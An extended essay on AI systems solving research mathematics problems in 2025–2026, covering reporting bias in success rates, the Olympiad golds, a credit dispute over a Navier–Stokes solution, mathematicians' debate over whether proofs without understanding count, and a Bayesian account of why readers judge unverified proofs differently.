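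Suppose a company announces ten solved problems, all with correct proofs, and each attempt cost $1,000. The announcement would read the same whether the company had made 20 attempts or 2,000.

| | 20 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 0.5% |
| Total cost | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Cost per solved problem | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of solving at least one of ten similar new problems | 99.9% | 4.9% |

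A mathematician with ten problems of the same kind should buy the system in the left-hand column and probably ignore the one on the right. The last row assumes that the new problems are as hard as the old ones and that success on one does not affect the chance of success on another. If the company had chosen problems it expected to be easy, both figures would be too high.

The number of attempts matters even more when nobody has checked the proofs by machine. If referees wrongly pass one flawed proof in 200, 2,000 flawed proofs will produce about ten apparent successes, while 20 will usually produce none. The risk is greater with AI because its mistakes are hard to spot. Tao explained in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, emphasising the wrong things, and that AI "has broken that signal". He thought requiring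 proofs in a formal language would in principle solve most of the problem.

Reporting bias matters less as attempts get cheaper. If an attempt cost ten cents and a computer checked every answer, a theorem would cost $200 even with the system that needed 2,000 attempts, and few people would care that it usually failed.

There are ways to supply the missing figures. The second batch of First Proof ran four publicly available systems on ten problems whose contributors knew the solutions but had never put them online, and sent the answers to expert referees. Tao reports that computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The headline figure of seven problems out of ten counts a pass by any of the four systems, so it's possible that no single system solved seven. OpenAI's October release gave the number of problems tried, which answered Willison's complaint about August.

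### Why the Olympiad golds changed some minds only a little

A true and fully reported result can still deserve only a small reaction if informed people expected it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues this about the gold-medal scores that OpenAI and Google announced in July 2025. Both companies' models solved the same five of the six problems. On a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, those five rated between 5 and 25 (easy to medium), and the sixth rated 50, which Chen calls brutal. An olympiad normally has two hard problems, but this one had only one, and it was far beyond any AI system.

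So the contest had almost nothing in the range where it could have told a slightly better model from a much better one. Either would probably have solved five problems and failed on the sixth. Earlier systems were already close to that level:

- In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system, had solved an olympiad problem rated 40.
- In May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad.
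- Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, solved the hardest of the five 2025 problems when testers gave it four tries, and it earned substantial partial credit on two others.

Epoch AI did find one real gain, in reliability. With one submission each, the new models produced five complete proofs in ordinary language without a logical gap. That is impressive because no program could check such proofs automatically, so the models had to meet human graders' standards.

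People who didn't know what earlier models could do should have changed their minds a great deal in July 2025, as Epoch AI acknowledged. Two people could therefore react very differently to the same medal and both be right, because they started with different information. But "I expected that" can also be an excuse. It is convincing only from someone who had already said what the models could do, as Epoch AI's writer had in an article before the contest.

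In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University gave other reasons for being unimpressed. She saw a bigger jump than Epoch AI did, writing that five public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had failed to produce a single completely correct solution to the same problems, and that AI reasoning was improving rather dramatically. But she objected that models often generate many solutions and submit the best, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the strongest paper. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, had said that the organisers could not verify what methods or computing the companies used, or whether people had helped. Research problems can also take years to solve, rather than hours like contest problems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that he arrived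 at Cambridge with his own gold medal but could not help any of the research mathematicians there.

Picking the best of many solutions makes a comparison with students unfair, but it doesn't make the submitted proofs any less correct. The gap between contests and research was real, but by the following February AI models had answered more than half of First Proof's research questions. Riehl had also described a test relevant to her own work, in which every model she asked about a certain kind of infinite-dimensional category made the same subtle mistake of assuming that a fact about ordinary categories carried over. She concluded that she would never trust a language model's proof that she could not verify herself, and that people should demand formal proofs from AI when accuracy matters. "And we aren't quite there, yet," she wrote. A year later OpenAI published a formal proof with each of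 its ten August results, which is the kind of evidence Riehl had said in advance would satisfy her.

Enthusiasts had made the opposite mistake before the Olympiad. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how its writer was "really freaked out" when OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, expected o3 to do extremely well at the Olympiad. But o3-mini, a smaller public model that OpenAI reported at 32% with a programming tool, then did worse on school competition problems than the writer had done in ninth grade. The most likely explanation was that FrontierMath asks for a number or another short answer, which a model can sometimes reach without the ideas that a proof requires. OpenAI also gave the model more time to reason in its own tests, which accounted for some of the difference. Glazer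 had overestimated what the score showed about o3, although OpenAI had another model at gold-medal level within months.

### Who solved Navier–Stokes

Even when a computer has checked a proof, people can reasonably question who deserves credit for it and how much the AI did alone. The most serious case is the September 2026 dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem. It set Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who say they worked together in a personal capacity, against OpenAI.

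Buckmaster and Alpöge had started from a research programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Tao (2026) describes it, one starts with a flow and adds a small, localised, rapidly varying ripple. The larger, slower flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the flow until it takes over. Then one adds a finer ripple and repeats, so that the flow breaks down, or "blows up", in a finite time. Earlier versions needed a rough outside force to keep the equations balanced. Buckmaster and Alpöge produced a blow-up with a smooth force for several equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). They had used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex for most of a year, and their breakthrough came on 15 August.

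OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the company's own effort, which began on 1 September after it heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The team assigned groups of AI agents, programs that use tools and work through a task in many steps, to every open Millennium problem and a few others. The official Navier–Stokes problem asks for a proof or disproof that smooth flows stay smooth, and the team suggested each version to separate groups. Nearly 100 agents first showed that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The team then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents found a solution with a smooth force, and formal checking took another 17 hours.

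Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it had learned about from his work. He also asked whether the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex could have played a part. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports his allegation that Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic, OpenAI's biggest competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to make their conversations public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results the night before OpenAI's announcement, far earlier than planned and before they had made the AI-generated arguments readable.

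TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives Bubeck's very different account of the same conversations. He says he approached the pair to recognise their priority, and in a screenshot of his first message he offers them "all the academic accolades". He denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. The two sides had discussed making Buckmaster the lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that version. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Bubeck and the team had acted with integrity and generosity.

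Nobody outside has tested these accounts of private calls, but some of the facts about how independently the AI worked come from OpenAI itself. Altman confirmed that rumours about Anthropic's models prompted the attempt. Such a rumour is valuable even though it contains no mathematics, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and worth spending a fortune on computing. Axios reports that OpenAI put the cost in millions of dollars. Willison (2026) estimated $15 million for the whole effort at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, and at the same rate the Navier–Stokes part would cost about $6.5 million.

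Bubeck's first message also described the proof as the work of a model "with very little human input". OpenAI says people divided the problem into versions, chose when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and used Codex to collect useful insights from different groups and pass them on. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics or could have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. If so, people managed the search but the agents found the argument. That is still remarkable, but "very little" understates how much people did to manage the search.

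The question of the Codex drafts is harder. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. In its announcement, however, it said that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the system. Scientific American reports that Bubeck told reporters the model had solved Euler by totally different means from the pair's but had taken a similar approach to Navier–Stokes. Similarity is weak evidence of copying here, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the underlying approach years earlier and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. According to TNW, the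 matter could be settled by knowing which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

Until those facts are public, it is reasonable to doubt that OpenAI's system solved the problem independently, but that doubt doesn't justify concluding that AI played a small part. The pair's drafts, which may have reached the model, already contained a great deal of AI-generated mathematics. Both sides in the dispute say that AI did much of the work, and they disagree about which people and which company should get the credit.

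### What survived November

The sceptics' complaints about particular announcements have held up better than their general conclusions about AI. In August 2026, about three months before the Riemann proof, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". They called the results so far stunning, and sorted them into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques that the experts on a problem had not known or had not thought to use. The unit distance disproof, for example, used algebraic number theory on a problem in geometry, where few people with that expertise had reason to look. They considered all this relatively low-hanging fruit, because none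 of it had required an extensive new theory.

As a general statement about capability, "nowhere near" turned out to be wrong. In October OpenAI's model settled or advanced hundreds of open problems, mostly from a single prompt each, and in November Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That was not an easy problem, since experienced mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years. An experienced mathematician guided Claude for months, so the proof is weaker evidence of autonomy. But Claude made a crucial suggestion, which puts it somewhere near its human partner's level in at least part of the job.

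The essay's two categories have held up better than its verdict. Many of the later headline results were also counterexamples, including the solutions to Navier–Stokes and the exotic four-dimensional sphere. The Riemann proof was not, but it might belong with the new uses of known techniques, since Alpöge had steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might combine. People will have to understand much more of the proof's 17 million lines before they can say whether it also contains a new theory. Schneier and his co-author had expected their distinction to be temporary, because they were confident that AI would one day invent new concepts and guessed that it would be "sooner rather than later".

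Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, went further in October. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) called Jacob Tsimerman's prediction of superhuman AI mathematics irresponsible, partly because it demoralises the young. He argued that even correct proofs of famous conjectures do not justify the prediction. A proof may succeed through a new concept, a powerful extension of existing methods or a computation too large for people, and each supports a different forecast. Famous open problems also suit AI particularly well, because people have already formulated the questions, developed the relevant concepts and written a large literature for it to search, so success on them need not carry over to inventing new questions and fields.

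One of Klainerman's objections was out of date within weeks. He had stressed that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution depended on a specially designed outside force, which he considered far more questionable than a case with no outside force. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper, made with AI throughout, which showed that the equations can blow up without such a force. The next day, Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, pointed out that they had not yet released a key numerical calculation. That was a good reason to wait at the time, but the proof now has a computer-checkable version.

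The November result does not address Klainerman's deeper objection about fluids. He thinks the forced solutions are probably highly unstable and teach us little about real fluids. He wants to know whether flows stay smooth for all time, apart from those that start in a suitably defined exceptional set of conditions. A single flow that blows up without a force does not settle this, because its starting conditions could belong to the exceptional set. In October, Klainerman judged this problem far beyond both humans and AI.

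Klainerman's caution about Lean also stands. He wrote that the label "Lean-verified" should not be conclusive by itself, because someone must still examine the formal statement and its assumptions. He cited work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found discrepancies between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes argument and its Lean version. These discrepancies mean that readers should not rely on the written argument to explain the proof, but they don't make the theorem in the code false. When the Lean maintainers certified the Riemann proof, they did the kind of examination Klainerman asked for.

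His complaint about the October release has held up too. He called it hostile because hundreds of results came out at once, with little explanation of their central ideas or of how they built on earlier work, and mathematicians had to do the checking. A company that publishes papers faster than people can read them should expect people not to believe most of the papers for a while.

Klainerman also wrote that handing theorem-proving over to AI entirely was "still far from today's reality". That was still literally true in November, since Alpöge had guided the Riemann proof, but it had become much less reassuring as a forecast. The November results did not test his central claim, that proving theorems does not establish an ability to invent concepts. People had posed both the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem and had defined the terms used in them. Evidence against his claim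 would be a definition or theory from a machine that mathematicians then chose to build on.

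## The case that understanding matters more than who proves the theorem

Klainerman's doubt that machines can invent concepts would end if a machine invented some. Many mathematicians have a complaint that no result could resolve. They accept that AI proves hard theorems, but they don't think proving theorems was ever the main purpose of their work.

The geometer William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, made the classic case for this view in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. As Collas (2026) recounts, Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He called it a myth that mathematicians can measure their progress by the theorems they deduce.

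Thurston was partly defending himself. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recall in *After Math* that in 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn cited one of his theorems as a cautionary example. He had offered a major insight without a sufficiently complete proof, which they feared could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Thurston replied with examples from his own career. As a young man, he said, he proved theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the small field, believing he was finishing it off. Many mathematicians now fear that machines will have the same effect. In his next subject, by his account, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and a community grew around them.

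### What people disliked about the four colour proof

Thurston also discussed the famous computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there was one, would have to contain at least one of 1,834 particular arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to check the arrangements and found that no such map could contain any of them.

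*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes what followed. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether a proof that no mathematician had surveyed in full was still a proof. At the 1978 congress in Helsinki, Haken himself distinguished the proof, a finite sequence of logical steps, from the demonstration that a person reads. The computer could print the steps on perhaps 30,000 pages, he said, "but who wanted to see it?" Gamburd concludes that people objected to what the machine left out, not to the machine. Thurston had similarly thought in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand why it was true as well as know that it was.

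Both writers put understanding first, so they may have been inclined to see the episode that way, and some mathematicians did worry about correctness. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof, also with a computer, partly because they had found the original too hard to check. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of 2005 ended the worry about correctness. But it did not give a short reason why four colours are enough, so anyone who had wanted one in 1976 still lacked it.

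Correctness was the bigger worry with Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Hales announced the proof in 1998. According to Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, a panel of 12 referees reported after four years that they were 99% certain of it but could not check all the computer calculations. The editors of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, had wanted more assurance but still published the proof in 2005. A formal verification in 2014 confirmed it.

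Unlike these older programs, AI is opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that Appel and Haken's computation was too long to survey but still transparent, because people knew its rules and could have applied them by hand. Nobody can follow the workings of a large neural network in that way. This matters a great deal if one has to trust the network, but much less once the network's argument is in Lean, where anyone can inspect any step. A reader of 17 million lines still lacks a view of the whole, as readers of Appel and Haken's proof did in 1976.

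### The complaint in 2026

The 25 Fields medallists who signed September's declaration apply Thurston's argument to machines. In the text, which Tao published, they describe famous problems as landmarks. Solving one was "a certain sign of new insights", which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The medallists fear that machines that determine ever faster whether statements are true or false could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also criticise rushed announcements that leave out earlier work, and they doubt that ideas from AI will ever become "fully alive" unless people are willing to develop them. They don't reject the technology, which they think could speed up genuine study.

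Tao's signature attracted particular attention. Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier. He had since changed his mind about the companies, though not because he thought less of their models. He now wrote that the situation had deteriorated markedly and that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society.

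The medallists mostly assert that understanding is the goal, but Henry Cohn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives a reason. People who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know, so non-mathematicians rarely ask the question whose answer would help most. A large stock of correct answers is therefore less useful than it looks. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) adds that nobody gains deep understanding passively, however good the teacher, because people have to question and rebuild an idea for themselves.

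Cohn applies this standard to a person too. Shinichi Mochizuki has published what he regards as a proof of the abc conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, but most mathematicians have been unable to understand it. Cohn argues that even if the proof is valid, it has not had the impact one would hope for, and that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". The example is less clear-cut than Cohn suggests. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported in 2018 that they had found a serious gap in the proof, so mathematicians may be ignoring Mochizuki's papers because they think the argument is wrong, rather than because they can't follow it.

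In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Max Weinreich (2026) calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics, but he does not belittle its abilities. He opens with an experiment by Ronnie Cheng, who had finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics. Before releasing it, Cheng gave the problem to an AI system called Danus, which solved it without seeing the paper and wrote an equivalent proof. Weinreich concludes that the profession will be over once such systems are widely available.

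In Weinreich's view, mathematicians value solving problems more than the solutions. They invite one another to speak about whatever they proved last, regardless of its importance, and they treasure the Riemann hypothesis partly because it is so hard that it prompts other research. A paper shows that its author has practised the art and fully understood a piece of mathematics, but a paper written by AI shows neither. Weinreich compares the human author of such a paper to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to get either a win and a loss or two draws, but nobody would think the win meant anything.

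Emails from about 150 mathematicians responding to Weinreich's essay led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which more than 100 people launched on 9 September. In its November statement on the Riemann proof, the association accuses AI companies of promoting a new value system that puts technical validity above accountability, clarity, accessibility and understanding. Its members hold that the hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics. They grant that the new proof builds on more than a century of human work, but they write that it "fails to advance mathematical understanding in the same way". They wrote this on the day the proof was announced, before anybody had time to learn much from it. The unit distance disproof also began as a bare result, and other researchers soon built on it.

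### Two meanings of "proof"

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists and deny that AI has really solved the problems. In September they distinguished two notions of proof. A proof in the logical sense is a valid chain of deductions that a machine can check without understanding anything. A proof in the intelligible sense contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on, connect with what they know and use again. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated deduction without first seeing why the theorem was true. AI can now produce the deduction without the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede accept that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes secures certainty and is a genuine contribution, but they consider it an answer and do not yet count it as a solution.

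They apply both parts of this standard to human work. They write that an intelligible argument that fails to establish its conclusion is at least as serious a problem, and they give Thurston's incomplete proofs as their example.

In their November essay on the Riemann hypothesis, De Toffoli and Duede give a further reason for wanting proofs that people can share. A proof lets readers believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check every step themselves. Someone who can't follow the proof has to rely on testimony. That is a loss, but the two philosophers acknowledge that mathematicians already rely on testimony often, since they trust colleagues' theorems in areas they don't know. A reader who runs Lean's kernel is trusting a small program that many people have examined, which is arguably better than trusting two referees.

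### What the profession actually rewards

David Bessis, who had warned in April that mathematicians had left themselves exposed, illustrates the trouble with his own career. He regards one of his best results, Theorem 0.5 in a paper he never submitted to a journal, as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it simple to state. Other people later built on those definitions, and a 700-page book uses the language he invented. But he owes his standing among mathematicians to a different paper, in which he used one of the definitions to settle a classical conjecture. He calls the self who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the self who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

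This arrangement worked for as long as a hard theorem guaranteed a new idea. *An Interactive Reading*, an online commentary on the essay, compares this to cryptography: solving a big conjecture used to certify that the solver had thought of something new, and AI may be breaking the code. The medallists make nearly the same point about proxies, but Bessis puts more of the blame on mathematicians. They chose to give no credit for definitions and to look down on explanation, so outsiders reasonably came to believe that theorems were the product.

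M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, turned this into a criticism of the medallists in his reply, published in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a group blog for mathematicians. Doğan completely agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But hiring committees go by publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. He argues that it would be strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently. He thinks 25 Fields medallists had an unusual chance to demand a change in how the profession gives credit, and wasted it.

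### Replies to the medallists

Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and finding it himself later helped him understand that part of mathematics far better. So he shares the medallists' belief that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it.

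Gowers objects to the declaration's claim that understanding is the primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, while others do the reverse. Gowers thinks mathematicians fall all along the spectrum between the two, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of them, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He made the same distinction about 25 years earlier in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, so he did not invent it to defend AI. He also discloses that OpenAI has given him free access to its models but has never paid him. His objection weakens the declaration's claim to speak for the whole discipline, but not the argument that mathematics as a shared activity would suffer if nobody understood its results.

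In Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, Michael Harris reports that Gowers and Hales both regard AI as the legitimate author of the unit distance counterexample. Partly for that reason, neither had endorsed the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines from June that reserves authorship for people. Harris supports the guidelines but doesn't think logic can settle the matter. He sees authorship as a social convention, and endorsing such a declaration as a political act that expresses one's values. If he is right, two people can agree on all the facts about how a proof was produced and still disagree about who its author is.

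Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in the same pair of responses that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has always changed. Geometric construction gave way to symbolic calculation and later to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. If interpreting an AI proof takes a whole community, that may help people decide what is worth understanding.

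The history supports Nguyen on the main point. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) recounts that Isaac Newton developed calculus with algebra but, for philosophical reasons, refused to publish it until he could present it geometrically. Hardly anyone now thinks that algebra needs such a defence. But in each of these earlier changes, somebody still understood the argument. Gamburd stresses that people devised the strategy of the four colour and Kepler proofs and could explain it to one another, and specialists understood the separate parts of the classification. A proof that nobody understood at all would be new. And if mathematicians are free to change their standards, they may choose either De Toffoli and Duede's or Nguyen's.

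Nguyen also compares solving famous problems to finding longitude at sea. Finding longitude once took great ingenuity and now takes a satellite receiver, and few people miss the old skill. The comparison works where people want only the answer, as sailors do. Cohn argues that mathematicians seldom want only the answer, because answering the next question depends on knowing why the last answer was true.

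In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford admits that he, like his colleagues, fears for his job, but he suspects that in many recent statements critics have confused such fears with the aim of research. He argues that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but should not preserve unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt assumes that AI will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics, but claims that human understanding can still deepen. He fears that it will stall if universities don't adapt. Litt shares the medallists' goal, but he expects more of AI than most of them have said they do.

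### Three claims that people run together

Critics of AI proofs often move quickly through three claims:

- The proof gives people no understanding.
- It is therefore of little value.
- It is therefore not a proof.

Whether a proof gives understanding is a question of fact, and the answer differs from proof to proof. When Gamburd wrote, soon after OpenAI released its 166-page Navier–Stokes solution, nobody had publicly said they had read all of it. But Tristan Buckmaster, who had also relied heavily on AI for his related results, explained the main ideas of those results to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Tao had already published an explanation of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Weinreich complains that this explanation was itself a report of AI-generated thoughts, which is a fair point about the human role but also suggests that machines can help with explaining. Cohn finds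 current models much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, and calls much of their output "math slop" that may still contain important new ideas. A mathematician who has learned nothing from a particular AI proof can say so without being in denial, but it would be a mistake to say that AI proofs never give understanding.

The value of a proof that nobody understands depends on what one wants from it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a correct proof of the hypothesis would remove the "if" from all of them, however unreadable it was. That would be valuable to someone who needs one of those theorems, but much less so to someone who hoped to learn why the primes behave as they do. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that correctness,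 in the sense of being formalisable, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value, or value for knowledge. Someone could agree with them, consider an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis nearly worthless, and still expect AI to settle every remaining Millennium problem next year.

Denying that a machine's correct deduction is a proof changes what counts as success, because a deduction that would have settled a famous conjecture under the older standard no longer does. De Toffoli and Duede are open about this, and a reader who keeps their definition in mind will not be misled about what the machine did. But other people may use the definition to support a forecast. The website that published their November essay introduced it with the conclusion that "mathematics is not under threat after all". The definition can't show that, because whether universities go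 on paying mathematicians will depend partly on what machines can do, which is the same under either definition.

Mathematicians could be moving the goalposts only if they deny that an AI's argument is a proof, because only that denial makes the test of the AI's ability harder. Calling a proof unilluminating or not worth much doesn't set a test of ability.

### Who held these values before

Many people valued understanding above bare proof long before AI could do research. Gamburd quotes Henri Poincaré, who died in 1912, as writing that to understand a theory it is not enough to know that the route is free of obstacles. The Clay Mathematics Institute says on its Navier–Stokes page that it asks for a proof because a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". In 2022 the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh imagined a machine that taught itself graduate mathematics overnight, and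 wrote that he cared only about its effect on people. Scholze also says, in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, that the goal of research is human understanding, but this is weaker evidence because he said it in June 2026, after the unit distance disproof.

It is harder to show that mathematicians lived by these values when they judged one another.

| Value | Did anyone hold it before AI succeeded? | Did mathematicians apply it to human work? |
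|---|---|---|
| A proof should explain why a theorem is true | Yes, including Poincaré and Thurston | Often, as in the complaints about the four colour proof |
| Explaining deserves as much credit as proving | Yes; Thurston thought the emphasis on credit for theorems held back progress | Rarely; jobs and prizes went mainly to people who proved theorems |
| An argument that people cannot follow is not a proof | Yes; Tymoczko raised the question, and De Toffoli defended a related view in 2021 | Rarely; the *Annals* published Hales's proof although referees could not check all of it |

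De Toffoli was already defending a notion of proof suited to human beings, which she did not reduce to deduction from axioms, in her 2021 paper *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, so she did not adopt it to keep a machine from winning. Someone who first took up the idea in November 2026, after years of calling the four colour theorem proved, has more to explain. They could reply that people understood Appel and Haken's strategy, even though nobody read every case. But then they would have to ask whether anyone understands the strategy of the Riemann proof. At least one person may understand part of it, since Levent Alpöge steered that search.

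Peter Sarnak also committed himself in advance, but to a test of ability. Tsimerman, his former student, had asked him what AI would need to do before Sarnak took it seriously. In a January 2025 lecture, Sarnak proposed giving a machine a conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan's, with no outside data or theory, and asking whether it is true. He expected the machine to fail because the known proof depends on theories that took people decades to build. The results of 2026 don't settle whether a machine could pass, since those systems had learned from the existing literature. The test is also much harsher than anything mathematicians ask of one another, as no human works without other people's theories.

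The row on credit is the most awkward for the critics. The medallists can answer that rewarding theorems was a sensible way to reward insight as long as the two went together, and that they can drop this measure now that AI has broken the link without caring any less about insight. But Bessis's career suggests that theorems were already an unreliable measure of insight before AI, and that mathematicians knew this and kept using them. At best, the profession sincerely believed that understanding mattered more but was slow to act on that belief.

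Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, wants universities to give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit they have given to proofs of open problems. Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that if mathematicians believe outsiders have misunderstood what they contribute, it is up to them to show it. Weinreich doubts that checking and digesting large numbers of AI papers will ever carry prestige, and would rather let anyone who demonstrates full command of a result claim co-ownership of it, even after publication. Under either scheme, mathematicians who prove theorems today would lose some of their standing. Adopting one would be better evidence that a department values understanding than a signature on a declaration.

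## How a belief about a model's strength changes the reading of evidence

Two mathematicians who want the same things from mathematics can still form opposite opinions of the same AI proof. Often neither has read all of it, so they judge the unread parts by what they already think of the system that wrote the proof. This is reasonable up to a point, which a little arithmetic can identify.

### Two readers and one proof

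Suppose a company announces an AI proof that nobody outside the company has checked. Reader A has seen many bad AI proofs and thinks about 5% of the announced ones are correct. Reader B has had better results with the models and thinks 60% are. Each figure is a prior, the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence. A and B then each spend an afternoon checking part of the proof, and neither finds an error.

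How much that should reassure them depends on how often they would also find no error in a wrong proof. Suppose readers find no error in 95% of correct proofs, and in the other 5% they misread a step and raise a false alarm. They also find no error in 40% of wrong proofs, because the mistake is in a part they skipped or is too subtle to catch. Finding no error is then 0.95 ÷ 0.40 = 2.375 times as probable if the proof is correct as if it is wrong. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

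Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines the prior with the likelihood ratio. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A's odds start at 5 ÷ 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 2.375 gives 0.125, which is a probability of 0.125 ÷ 1.125, or about 11%. B's odds start at 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, and rise to about 3.56, which is a probability of 78%.

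Neither reader has reasoned badly. Both raised their odds that the proof is right by the same factor that afternoon, but A still thinks it is probably wrong and B thinks it is probably right. Someone who heard only their conclusions might think that A was in denial or that B was gullible.

Now suppose that Lean accepts a formal version of the proof and that experts in the field confirm that it states the intended theorem. Suppose this outcome is 1,000 times as probable for a correct proof as for a wrong one. A's odds rise from 0.125 to 125, a probability of 99.2%, and B's rise to about 3,560, a probability of more than 99.9%. The gap between them shrinks from 67 percentage points to less than one. The Lean maintainers supplied this kind of evidence when they certified the Riemann proof.

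After both pieces of evidence, a reader who had given the proof one chance in a million of being correct would still put it at about 0.2%, and no evidence can move a reader who gave it no chance at all. People also have to agree on how strong the evidence is. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, a paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, argues that ideally rational people can drift apart even when they share an endless stream of evidence. A and B converge because both accept that Lean rarely passes a wrong proof.

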